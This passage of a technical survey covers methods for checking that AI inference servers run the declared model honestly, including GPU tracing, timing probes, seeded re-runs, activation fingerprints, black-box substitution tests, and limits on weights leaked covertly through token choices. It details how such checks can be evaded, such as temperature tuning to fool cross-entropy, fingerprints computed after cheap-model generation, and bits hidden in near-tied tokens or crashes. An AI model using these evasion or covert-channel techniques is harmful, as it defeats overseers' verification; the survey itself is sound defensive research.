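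Earlier systems traced only the CPU. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to GPUs. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps. All active threads in a warp execute the same instruction, so WarpGuard makes one 16-byte record for the whole warp. Whenever the CPU launches a kernel, WarpGuard also records the kernel's identity, its thread count and the point in the program that launched it. Without these details, an attacker could substitute another genuine kernel, and the CPU and GPU traces would each look normal.

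The evidence that WarpGuard detects tampering is thin. Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced one published attack, in which an overflow in a GPU kernel diverted execution to a function that should never have run. WarpGuard accepted the normal run and flagged the forbidden jump in the attack. They only argue that it would also detect modified kernels, substituted kernels and changed thread counts. The prototype does not check the CPU traces, and a person has to compare the launch records with the rules. The paper gives no false positive rate.

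The protection against modified kernels also looks weaker than the paper claims. The paper says the hash covers all of a kernel's instruction bytes, but the prototype hashes only each instruction's position and operation code. Changing a constant inside an instruction would probably not change the hash. The hash function, FNV-1a, is not cryptographic, so an attacker could also construct a different kernel with a matching hash.

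Lindenmeier and colleagues measured the overhead on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA board for robots and similar devices. Across eight image models, recording every block of code made inference take 15.5 to 120 times as long, and recording only the start of each function made it take 1.9 to 6.9 times as long. They call this moderate, but a busy inference service would need at least twice as many GPUs to handle the same load. Most of the delay came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code. Built-in hardware tracing adds less than 5% overhead on CPUs, but NVIDIA offers no public equivalent for GPUs.

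WarpGuard assumes that the operating system and the GPU driver are trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against an administrator who controls the host. It can also miss changed weights, a changed temperature or a miscalculating chip, because these can leave the program's execution path intact. It doesn't cover new code that an attacker writes into GPU memory, and a hijacked kernel could alter its own records before the CPU collects them. Using it with vLLM is harder because vLLM compiles its Triton kernels at run time, and WarpGuard needs their maps beforehand. The launch records may be the most useful part for an inference server, since an unfamiliar kernel would stand out in them, but the paper doesn't report their overhead separately.

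### Timing and memory probes

An auditor may also want to know whether a GPU is doing undeclared work. The GPU's own usage counters are unreliable if the operator is dishonest, because whoever controls the host can reset or forge them. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) instead send the GPU tasks and time its answers. A late answer suggests that something else is using the same part of the chip.

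| Probe | Task | What a delay suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Search for an input whose hash is below a target, using a lot of memory | Load on the general arithmetic units or memory |
| Sequential puzzle | Carry out a long chain of squarings, each of which needs the previous result | Load on the general arithmetic units |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large random matrices | Load on the tensor cores |
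| Memory test | Hash random parts of a large block that should be in GPU memory | The block has moved to the host's main memory |

In tests on a T4 and an H100, language models running on the same GPU delayed the puzzle answers, and larger models generally caused longer delays. The time to solve a hash or matrix puzzle also varies by chance on an idle GPU, so an auditor needs several samples.

The memory test gave the clearest result. With a 60 GB block on an H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in main memory rather than GPU memory. Running a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, which was too big for the GPU's memory, pushed out part of the block and caused a visible delay. Monfared and colleagues set no alarm thresholds and report no false positive or false negative rates. The timings may no longer separate clearly if an operator tries to evade detection.

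In measurements over ten minutes with a language model running, the puzzles ran continuously, used more power and noticeably reduced the number of tokens per second. The memory test ran at random intervals of up to two minutes and had a negligible effect on power and speed, but its block has to stay in memory throughout. On an H100 with 80 GB, a 60 GB block leaves 20 GB. Llama 3.1 8B would fit with about 4 GB to spare, so the test could miss it, while a larger model that the operator had declared might not fit at all. The test therefore suits a GPU that should be idle better than one that is serving customers.

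The probes also do not identify the model or check its replies. If a provider replaced Llama 3.1 8B with another model of the same size and design, the timings would probably stay the same.

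## Checking outputs against a trusted re-run

Most of the checks so far cover one part of the computation and run on the machine that may be at fault. A verifier can check the whole computation, from prompt to finished reply, by repeating it on a machine it trusts. The most sensitive version of this check requires the weights, the specification and a log of each prompt, reply and seed. A damaged weight, a wrong temperature and a substituted model all show up as unexpected tokens, so the operator still has to find the cause.

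### One pass for the whole reply

A server has to decode a reply one token at a time. The verifier already has the finished text, so it can get the logits for every position by processing the prompt and reply in a single prefill pass.

Checking a reply with a prefill pass takes much less work than decoding it again. To decode 512 tokens for one request, a GPU reads the 16 GB of weights of Llama 3.1 8B 512 times, about 8 TB in total, while a short prefill pass can read them once. A busy server shares each read of the weights among all the requests in a batch, which narrows the gap. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of prefill at three to five times that of decode, and Rinberg and colleagues put it at three to ten times.

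The verifier checks each token given the preceding text that the server actually sent, even if it would have picked a different token earlier. In the Feynman example, a verifier that would have generated "Queens" records one small mismatch at "New York City" and then continues from the server's wording. If it continued from its own wording, it would find mismatches throughout the rest of the reply.

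The re-run need not add random noise. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scored the same sequences twice on one engine and found exactly zero difference. With such a fixed set-up, any remaining difference comes from how the server computed the reply.

### When exact matching works

The simplest test is whether the two results are equal. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service built for this test. Two separate machines with H100 GPUs ran the same 1,000 prompts with identical software, and the researchers hashed each prompt together with its logits and tokens. All the hashes matched over 10,000 runs. An operator whose computation is bitwise reproducible should use this test, because a single differing bit shows a departure from the expected computation and nobody has to choose a threshold. The test is useless if machines that run the computation correctly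 can give different results. In the same study, logits from an A100 and an H100 differed by about 0.0000001, which is enough to change the hash, so the design uses separate groups of verifiers for each type of GPU.

With ordinary kernels, a re-run often fails to reproduce even the text of a whole reply. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B at temperature zero and compared passes that process one token with passes that process four. The wider passes changed 90 of 150 replies, each only 128 tokens long. In every changed reply, the first difference occurred where the leading token was ahead by 0.375 or less. A verifier's prefill pass is far wider than four tokens, so it can cause the same kind of change.

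Comparing outputs token by token tolerates occasional mismatches that would fail a comparison of whole replies. In Karvonen and colleagues' honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B with a shared seed, over 99% of tokens matched what the verifier expected. On an H200, the spread of the results implies a mismatch rate of about 0.6%, or about three tokens in a 512-token reply. If mismatches were independent, only about 4% of honest replies of that length would match completely. The verifier therefore has to measure how serious each mismatch is.

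### Scoring the claimed token

Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, does this by repeating the server's sampling step. The verifier takes the logits z from its prefill pass, regenerates the noise g from the seed, and adds them as vLLM does. If c is the token that the server claims to have sampled, its score is

score(c) = max_i (z_i + T × g_i) − (z_c + T × g_c)

The score is the verifier's highest total minus the claimed token's total. In the earlier three-token example, the totals were 2.30, 2.25 and −0.20. If the server sent the first token, the score is 0. If it sent the second, the score is 0.05, which rounding could plausibly explain, since neighbouring bf16 logits can be 0.125 apart. If it sent the third, the score is 2.50, which is suspicious.

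A score of 2.50 is still not proof. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B on an H200, one token in 1,000 scored above 0.12, one in 10,000 above 1.93 and one in 100,000 above 4.28. At those rates, an honest server would produce between 10 and 100 scores as high as 2.50 in a million tokens. With 4-bit weights, high scores were far more common, and one token in 100 scored above 1.04.

These figures exclude tokens that the verifier's filters removed, which score infinity. One such score would make any average infinite, so the verifier caps all scores. Karvonen and colleagues found that a cap at the 99.9th percentile of honest scores generally works well for quantization. For Llama, that cap would reduce the 2.50 to 0.12. The lower cap suits steady departures that produce many small differences, but a cap at the 99.999th percentile worked better for rare bugs, where the size of a few scores matters most.

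The temperature multiplies the noise, not the logits, so a score has the same meaning at every temperature. At temperature zero the noise disappears, and the score is the distance from the highest logit.

Samplers that use the inverse probability transform need a different score because the seed gives a single point u on a line divided among the tokens. Rinberg and colleagues treat that point as slightly uncertain and calculate how much of a narrow bell curve around u falls within the claimed token's section. If u is 0.48, the first token's section ends at 0.490, and the curve has a standard deviation of 0.005, the first token gets about 98%, the second 2% and the third practically nothing. For samplers without a convenient formula, Karvonen and colleagues suggest adding small random errors to the logits, repeating the sampling step about 1,000 times, and counting how often the claimed token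 is chosen.

The choice of sampler affects how strictly a verifier can check its output. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for verifiable inference in commercial services, rejects the single-draw method because a tolerance for rounding would give every token, however improbable, a small chance of passing. Honest runs of this design may still produce different tokens, so it also needs a tolerance.

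Such scores should expose faults like the one Anthropic disclosed in 2025. A bug in its inference service had kept the most likely tokens from being sampled and had gone unnoticed for weeks. Some English prompts got replies with Thai or Chinese characters. A verifier without the same bug would have found high scores wherever the server had skipped a token that was much more likely than the others.

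### Calibration on honest runs

The verifier can judge an average score only by comparing it with scores from honest runs. To calibrate the test, the operator runs the specification on trusted hardware, scores the results, and chooses a threshold that honest batches rarely exceed. If the specification allows several types of GPU, the calibration has to include them all.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 2,000 prompts in nine configurations, with up to 512 tokens per reply:

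- The reference configuration ran vLLM on one H200.
- Four honest variants used four H200s, one A100, four A100s, or Hugging Face's Transformers library on an H200.
- Four faulty configurations had 4-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache, a temperature of 1.1, or the wrong seed.

The paper speaks of about a million tokens per configuration, but its detailed tables list roughly 400,000 to 800,000, depending on the model.

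Many tokens match the re-run even when something is wrong. With the wrong seed, 76% of Llama's tokens still matched, because often only one continuation is likely. With 4-bit weights, 92% matched, which leaves about 24 mismatches in 300 tokens, compared with two in an honest run. A single reply may contain too few mismatches for a firm judgement, so the verifier averages scores over a batch of tokens.

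The table shows how well the averages separated faulty batches from honest ones for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. As before, 0.50 is no better than guessing and 1.00 is perfect. The scores cover only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
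| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper's summary gives a figure above 0.999 for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens, which includes thresholds with any false positive rate. At the stricter limit on false positives, the figure is 0.977, which is still good and more relevant to an operator who has to investigate each alarm. Across the three models, the 8-bit cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

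These results are probably somewhat optimistic for single replies. The researchers built each batch from random tokens across many replies, and split individual tokens rather than whole replies between calibration and testing. Tokens from one reply share a subject and style, so 300 consecutive tokens are likely to carry less information than 300 drawn from many replies. Results could also differ on prompts outside the calibration set.

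### Mixed hardware and rare faults

In the last column of the table, the higher temperature still couldn't be distinguished from differences between honest GPU set-ups after 10,000 tokens. When server and verifier both used one H200 with vLLM, about 99.9% of this model's tokens matched. The rate was 98% with four GPUs, 97% on an A100 and 95% with Transformers. The paper's claim that over 98% of tokens match therefore doesn't hold for every honest set-up.

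The runs with Transformers show that calibration requires a decision about what to accept. Their average score was 0.06, slightly above the 4-bit model's 0.05 and well above the 8-bit cache's 0.02. Karvonen and colleagues considered this too large to treat as noise and left those runs out of the honest group in their main results. Including these runs made the 8-bit cache hard to detect as well. An operator who accepts both engines could keep a separate threshold for each, provided the log records which engine served the request and the server cannot falsify that record.

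When the operator and verifier used the same GPU type, number of GPUs and engine, the verifier could again detect even the smallest changes. The operator loses some flexibility, because the verifier needs a copy of every set-up in service.

Changing how the scores are combined helps detect rare faults. On mixed hardware, the ordinary average missed the simulated bug in which the sampler occasionally picks at random between the top two tokens. When the researchers set every score below the 99.99th percentile to zero, so that only the most extreme tokens counted, detection became perfect at 10,000 tokens. The paper's main text implies that this also restores detection of the temperature change, but the paper reports results for this method only on the bug. An operator can calculate several averages from the same scores with almost no extra computation and set a threshold for each, although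 each extra threshold adds some false alarms.

Karvonen and colleagues also suggest a simpler calibration that needs only one reference machine. The operator makes a small deliberate change, such as using an 8-bit cache, and treats any score up to the one this change produces as normal. This avoids testing every GPU type, but it cannot detect an 8-bit cache or other equally subtle changes.

### Why average likelihood is easy to match

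If the provider does not reveal the seed, the verifier can still calculate the probability its own model assigns to each token. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so unlikely tokens raise it. Cross-entropy detected the temperature of 1.1 on mixed hardware where Token-DiFR did not, because a higher temperature makes the server pick unlikely tokens more often. To detect quantization, it needs about five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR.

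A provider can defeat a check on average cross-entropy by lowering the sampling temperature, because very different sets of tokens can have the same average. Quantization tends to raise the cross-entropy because the quantized model more often picks tokens to which the original model gives low probability. A lower temperature brings it back down. For Qwen3-8B, the average was 0.38 in honest runs, 0.40 with 4-bit weights, and 0.37 with 4-bit weights at temperature 0.89.

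In the same attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the detector did little better than guessing. The paper reports that the researchers tuned the temperature until the averages matched, but its detailed results show they overshot, as the attack averaged 0.46, compared with 0.50 for honest runs. Their detector flags only averages that are too high, so a test that also flagged low ones might have caught this attempt. The provider could have evaded that test too by setting the temperature to about 0.94.

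Token-DiFR still detected the attack, because lowering the temperature does not make a 4-bit model choose the tokens the correct model would choose with the same noise. In the tests, the lower temperature slightly raised the score.

Cross-entropy also depends on what the customer asks for. Even when an honest server produces both, a list of consecutive numbers has low cross-entropy and a list of random numbers has high cross-entropy. The verifier should therefore calibrate the measure on prompts similar to those whose outputs it will check.

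### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

A token is weak evidence of the computation behind it, because a damaged model usually picks the same token as the correct one. The server can provide more evidence by saving some of the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes for each token. The verifier recomputes these activations in its prefill pass and compares them with the saved ones. This check needs no seed, but the provider has to modify its server and send extra data with the reply.

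*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a compact record for checking outputs against a re-run. Just before the logits, Llama 3.1 8B represents each token by 4,096 values, which would take 8,192 bytes to store. Every 32 tokens, the server selects only the 128 largest values, because rounding disturbs small values more. It then finds a polynomial that passes through 128 points, each pairing a value with its position in the list, and stores the polynomial's coefficients. Each record takes 258 bytes, so a 512-token reply needs about 4 KB.

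The verifier finds its own 128 largest values and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. If the server's list contained the same position, the polynomial returns the server's value. Otherwise it returns an essentially arbitrary number, which usually counts as a mismatch. The verifier compares the exponents, which give each value's approximate size, and then the remaining digits. A record fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the digits differ too much.

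In the tests, honest runs on A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs with three attention implementations had at most 28 exponent mismatches. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos in every reply produced at least 67, and substituting another model produced at least 125. Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy, but they chose the thresholds after analysing these same errors, so an operator should recheck the thresholds on new hardware. They also found only a small margin between FP8 and bf16, and expect that distinguishing them reliably will require using the same device and attention implementation for the original run and the re-run.

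Activation-DiFR instead compresses the values with a random matrix. The server and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same matrix, and each multiplies its activations by it to get a much shorter list. This random projection roughly preserves the distance between the two sets of activations. For example, if the server has the values (3, 1, 2), the verifier has (3, 1, 1), and the matrix is the single row (0.6, 0, 0.8), the server sends 3.4 and the verifier gets 2.6. The difference of 0.8 is close to the true distance of 1. A single row can miss some differences completely, such as one in the middle value here, so the real method uses several rows.

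With Activation-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues needed two tokens to detect 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B with high accuracy, and 16 to detect the 8-bit cache. To detect the 8-bit cache in Llama 3.1 8B at their 0.999 level, Activation-DiFR needed about 0.3 bytes per token and TOPLOC about 0.6. When an A100 served the Qwen model and an H200 checked it, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC 32. Karvonen and colleagues were testing their own method, though they retrained the classifier for both methods and did not hold TOPLOC to its fixed thresholds.

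Neither kind of fingerprint shows that the correct model sampled the text. A provider can write the reply with a cheap model, run the finished text once through the correct model, and send the fingerprints from that pass. These fingerprints will match because the verifier runs the same text through the same model. Rinberg and colleagues describe such fingerprints as proof that somebody can reconstruct the computation, which is weaker than proof that the computation produced the reply.

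This trick seems to save the provider money, although Karvonen and colleagues argue that it saves nothing because the provider must still run the correct model. The provider has to keep that model in memory, but it can use the same fast prefill as the verifier. If prefill costs a fifth as much as decoding and the cheap model costs a tenth as much as the correct one, the provider spends about 30% of what it would cost to decode with the correct model. Fingerprints also cannot reveal a wrong seed or temperature, because the sampler uses these only after the model has computed its activations. The results table for Activation-DiFR shows this, with a value of 0.51 for both at the strict limit on false positives.

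*INTELLECT-2* (2025), which trained a reasoning model partly on unvetted machines, combined TOPLOC with separate checks of the sampling and the data. It reports that verification was up to 100 times as fast as generation. Karvonen and colleagues likewise recommend combining Activation-DiFR with Token-DiFR when the operator needs the highest confidence.

Ong and colleagues warn that a customer might also use fingerprints to attack an honest provider, by searching for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors so that an honest reply fails the check. This matters most where a failed check costs the provider money. A second re-run on hardware identical to the server's would help settle a dispute over a failed check.

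### Tests that need only the text

Many customers get neither a seed nor fingerprints, but they can still compare a service's replies with those of a copy they trust. These black-box tests check whether both sets of replies could come from the same distribution. They don't show whether any particular reply is right.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this check as a two-sample problem. The auditor collects several replies to each prompt from both the system being checked and the trusted re-run, then compares pairs of replies character by character. If both sources run the same model, replies from different sources should be about as similar as replies from the same source. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the difference between the two sets of replies. To see whether the MMD is larger than chance would produce, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the labels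 showing which source each reply came from and recalculates it.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one reply from the service per prompt:

1. The auditor generates 100 replies to the same prompt with a trusted copy of the model.
2. The copy ranks every token in each reply by how likely it was at that point. A reply's score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so a reply with ranks 1, 1 and 4 scores 0.46.
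3. The auditor finds the service's percentile among the 100 trusted replies.
4. After 100 prompts, the auditor tests whether the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, as they should be if the models are the same.

One trial uses 100 replies of up to 30 tokens each from the service and up to 300,000 tokens from the auditor's own copy. The prompts can be ordinary user questions, which makes the audit harder for a provider to recognise and evade.

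Zhu and colleagues varied the share of replies that came from a substitute and averaged the detection rate over all shares from 0% to 100%. A test that detected every substitution at any share would score 1.00. Both tests allowed 5% false positives, so a score near 0.05 means the test detected practically nothing.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
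| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.892–0.895 | 0.766–0.802 |

The rank-based test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data. But it usually failed to detect 8-bit models, while Token-DiFR detects comparable changes within a few thousand tokens. One trial of the rank-based test uses a similar number, about 3,000 tokens from the service, so the shared seed seems to explain Token-DiFR's better result, though the two studies used different models and settings.

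The two tests gave different results for one commercial service running Mistral 7B. MMD flagged it in every trial, and the rank-based test flagged it in 19%. MMD's rate was so high because the service left out the space at the start of each reply, and it fell to 21% once the researchers restored the space. Both tests are fairly robust to a change of hardware. When the trusted model moved from an A6000 GPU to an A100, the rank-based test flagged 6% to 9% of trials and MMD flagged 8% to 14%, slightly more than the intended 5%.

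Zhu and colleagues did not test a provider that knows the method. Such a provider could use the correct model for prompts that are likely to give unusual ranks and a cheaper model for the rest.

Results from 2026 suggest that black-box tests work well when someone replaces the whole model. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the limit of what a model knows and compares the answers with stored ones from the official service. The auditor doesn't need the weights, so the method also works for closed models. It detected all 155 substitutions in the study and raised no alarm in 16 tests of the correct model, but with so few of these tests, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 17%. All the substitutions were ones that would save the provider money. The method is designed to tolerate ordinary differences in how services run the same model.

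Quantized versions are harder to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* tested a 4-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B as the substitute. On questions with many plausible answers, the test flagged 42% of the substitute's replies, with a false positive rate of about 5%. It flagged only 6% when few answers were plausible, which is hardly better than chance. If a provider sent one request in ten to the 4-bit version, an auditor would need about 72 queries to detect it, using questions with many plausible answers. Small changes in temperature were undetectable.

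Two other papers are more pessimistic about output-based checks. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) describes them as unreliable against quantized or partial substitution, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) says they often have limited robustness. Both statements summarise earlier research, so they add little new evidence. They are compatible with *KBF*'s results, because a different model is much easier to detect than a quantized copy of the right one.

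### Choosing a test

An operator who controls both machines can use exact matching or Token-DiFR, and add fingerprints if short replies need individual checks. An outside customer is usually limited to cross-entropy or a black-box test, unless the provider offers seeds or runs the model at temperature zero.

| Test | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching, as in *EigenAI* | Weights, seed, same GPU type and kernels | Any change in the logits or tokens it compares | Nothing in those values, but honest changes of hardware set it off |
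| Token-DiFR | Weights, seed and sampler code | Wrong seed in about 100 tokens, 4-bit weights in about 300, 8-bit cache in 1,000 to 5,000 | Small temperature changes and some rare bugs on mixed hardware |
| Cross-entropy | Weights and sampling settings | Wrong temperature, serious bugs, quantization with more tokens | A quantized model at a suitably lower temperature |
| TOPLOC | Weights and about 8 bytes per token from the server | Another model or a changed prompt from one record per 32 tokens | Text from a cheaper model, wrong sampling settings, often FP8 |
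| Activation-DiFR | Weights and roughly 0.3 to 7 bytes per token from the server | 4-bit weights in two to four tokens, 8-bit cache in about 16 | Text from a cheaper model, wrong sampling settings |
| MMD | Several replies per prompt from the service and a trusted copy | Another model, hidden prompts, many 4-bit versions | Most 8-bit versions, and a missing space can set it off |
| Rank-based test | Weights and one reply per prompt from the service | Another model, hidden prompts, fine-tuning, many 4-bit versions | Most 8-bit versions |
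| *KBF* | Access to the official service | All 155 replacements by another model | Probably small changes to the same model |
| *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* | Text replies to chosen questions | A 4-bit version, if many answers are plausible | Small temperature changes, 4-bit versions on predictable questions |

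## Limiting what a compromised server can leak through its outputs

An attacker who controls the inference server could hide secret data, such as the weights, in its replies for an accomplice outside. Re-running the replies with a known seed also limits how much data the attacker can hide, because the data can be hidden only in the choice of tokens and a fixed seed removes most of that choice. Rinberg and colleagues calculated how much a server could still leak without failing the check.

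This limit applies only to an attacker who wants to stay hidden. An attacker who doesn't mind being caught can fill the replies with data until somebody stops the server.

### The design and its assumptions

A gateway logs every prompt, reply and seed, and an isolated verification server re-runs a random selection. The limit on leaks depends on six assumptions.

| Assumption | What could happen otherwise | How to support it |
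|---|---|---|
| The log matches what left the data centre | The server sends one reply and logs another | A separate logging device signs a hash of every entry with a key that only it holds |
| The attacker cannot predict which replies the verifier selects | The server hides data only in the others | A TEE makes the selection |
| The verification server works correctly | Altered replies pass | Simple code that rarely changes, or several servers under separate teams |
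| The verification server leaks nothing | The attacker steals its copy of the weights instead | The network lets out only its verdicts |
| The attacker cannot choose the seed | The server picks a seed that gives the reply it wants | A trusted generator creates the seeds, and the gateway limits retries |
| There are no side channels | Data leaves through the timing or length of replies | A steady sending pace, padded lengths and separate machines |

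An attacker who has broken into the inference server may also have reached the verification server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest having the verification server run a version of the code from before the intrusion, or keeping it offline most of the time. Both measures are easier there than on the inference server because no customer is waiting for the verifier's results.

The assumption about side channels is the hardest to guarantee, because a re-run doesn't check when or how the server sent its tokens. Even crashes can carry information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs has about 96 hardware failures a day. An attacker who faked that many could encode up to 13 bits in the point where each reply broke off, or about 1,000 bits a day in total. That rate is too slow to leak the weights,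 but it would leak a 256-bit encryption key in about five hours.

### From acceptable tokens to bits

If the verifier would accept any of k tokens at some position, the server's choice there can carry at most log₂ k bits. One acceptable token carries nothing, two carry one bit, and eight carry three. The limit for a whole reply is the sum over its positions:

L = Σ_t log₂ k_t

Rinberg and colleagues estimate that rounding leaves a choice of tokens at about 2% of positions, usually between two. A compromised server could then use these choices to leak an average of 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 bits per token. If it could freely choose any of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B, it could leak about 17 bits per token, roughly 850 times as much.

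On a GPU that produces 2,000 tokens per second, leaking the 16 GB of weights would take about six weeks at 17 bits per token and about 100 years at 0.02 bits per token. A 4-bit copy would take a quarter as long in either case.

The 2% figure is rough. In one test, the researchers sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times and combined the replies into a tree that branches wherever they differ. About 5% of the points in the tree had more than one continuation. With Llama 3.1 8B on their own vLLM server, the share was 0.2%. Both shares are probably too low, because a point that only one reply reached cannot show a branch.

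### Three theorems, one with a faulty formula

Rinberg and colleagues define a game to prove limits that hold for any way of hiding data. The server receives a seed and a random string of n bits, which stands for the weights. It sends a reply, and a checking program called the warden accepts or flags it. The attacker wins if the warden accepts the reply and an accomplice recovers all n bits. A blind guess succeeds with probability 2^−n, so only success beyond that counts.

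Theorem 5.1 covers the case where the accomplice knows the seed. If the warden accepts N different replies, the accomplice can distinguish at most N messages, so the attacker's advantage for an n-bit secret is at most (N − 1)/2^n. With a ten-bit secret and four acceptable replies, the advantage is at most 3/1,024.

The theorem gives no useful limit on the false positive rate. Its warden allows an average of τ bits of surprise per token, where a token of probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p. The formula for the false positive rate gives more than 100% unless τ is at least log₂ of the vocabulary size, about 17 bits. At that setting, the limit on leaks is no lower than if the server could choose tokens freely. The false positive rate therefore has to be measured in experiments.

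The other two theorems assume that the accomplice does not know the seed. They use a simplified model in which each position has q acceptable tokens with probability p and only one otherwise. Theorem 5.3 limits the leak to (p + δ) × log₂ q bits per token, where δ is a small margin. With p = 0.02 and q = 2, the limit is slightly more than 0.02 bits per token.

The margin is necessary because a choice at one open position changes the text after it, which changes which later positions are open. A server with unlimited time could search for a reply with unusually many open positions. The theorem therefore assumes a limit on the number of attempts, which an operator could enforce by requiring a minimum output speed. It also requires random values that depend on all the tokens so far, and a seed with more bits than the reply could carry (about 8,700 bits for 512 tokens).

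Theorem 5.2 is meant to give a stronger guarantee in return for a more demanding design, in which the server gets the random values for a token only after committing to the previous one. Rinberg and colleagues call the result "a very strong bound" and describe Theorem 5.3 as slightly weaker. The printed formula for the leak per token is

log₂ q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) × log₂(q − 1)

where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). With p = 0.02 and q = 2, this gives 1 − 0.14 − 0 = 0.86 bits. That is about 43 times the 0.02 bits from Theorem 5.3, so the printed bound is much weaker than the one it is supposed to improve on.

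The error seems to come from a formula in the paper's appendix, which describes a channel that delivers the wrong symbol 98% of the time. With only two symbols, such a channel is almost as good as a perfect one, because the receiver can reverse every symbol. But the 98% of tokens that the server cannot control are random, so about half of them match the intended symbol. This makes the error rate 49% and the capacity 1 − h(0.49), or about 0.0003 bits per token, which would fit the description in the text. Until somebody corrects the proof, 0.02 bits is the safer figure for planning.

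### What the experiments measured

Rinberg and colleagues tested two dense models (Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B) and two mixture-of-experts models (Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B). Each model answered 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, with up to 500 tokens per reply. The researchers used Token-DiFR, the seeded score that Karvonen and colleagues also use, to count the acceptable tokens at each position, and then added up the bits rather than simulating an attacker.

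The score alone was poorly calibrated. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens got the worst possible score, the same as many absurd alternatives. The method therefore also uses the token's rank by its original logit. A token with a good score is "safe". One with a bad score is "suspicious" if it ranks in roughly the top eight, and "dangerous" otherwise. A suspicious token counts as 3 bits and a dangerous one as about 17.

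For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a compromised server could still leak less than 0.5% of what it could by choosing tokens freely, which slows the leak by a factor of at least 200. With the model's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, 0.5% is about 0.09 bits per token, about four times the simple estimate of 0.02.

The factor of 200 overstates the benefit against a careful attacker. A server that chose tokens freely would send gibberish, which a simple text filter could catch. If its replies must look natural, it can hide only about as many bits as the text's entropy. Llama's honest replies in the previous section had an average cross-entropy of 0.50, or about 0.7 bits per token if the logarithms are natural. Compared with that, 0.09 bits per token is about an eightfold slowdown. The slowdown is larger for prompts with many plausible answers, which an accomplice would probably prefer.

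The paper's abstract gives a false positive rate below 1% (10^−2) for the headline result, but its list of contributions gives 0.01% (10^−2 percent). At 1%, an honest 500-token reply would contain five falsely flagged tokens on average, while at 0.01%, only about one such reply in 20 would contain any.

The lower figure is probably correct. An appendix plots the false positive rate in percent, and Cankaya and colleagues also read it as 10^−4. A later test of the same rule on Llama 3.2 3B, described below, implies about one dangerous token per 13,000 honest ones, or 0.008%.

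### Tests against a server that hides data

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested detection against simulated attacks. They first used the three classes as an alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. It missed every attack by a server that did not know the seed, and it also went off in every series of 250 honest replies. It missed the attacks because the server's altered tokens were all likely ones, which counted as suspicious at worst. The false alarms occurred because rounding in honest runs occasionally produced a mismatch on an unlikely token, which counted as dangerous.

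Rinberg and colleagues did not propose this alarm and left operators to combine the scores. But the result shows a gap in the headline figure, which seems to include 3 bits for a position only if an honest run produced a suspicious token there. A compromised server could send suspicious tokens much more often, so the limit holds only if the operator also monitors how often they occur.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead combined evidence across replies. After each reply, their test checks whether a token differed from the expected one and how far ahead the expected token was. A running score rises if such mismatches are more common than in honest calibration runs, and the test raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs, provided honest traffic still resembles the calibration runs.

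The table shows how the test performed. The last two columns cover a server that knew the seed, deviated only where two tokens were almost tied, and leaked at the highest rate tested.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Leak without the seed, bits per token | Typical number of replies before the alarm | Leak with the seed, bits per token | Attacks detected within 250 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
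| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.40% | 0.105 | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.183 | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
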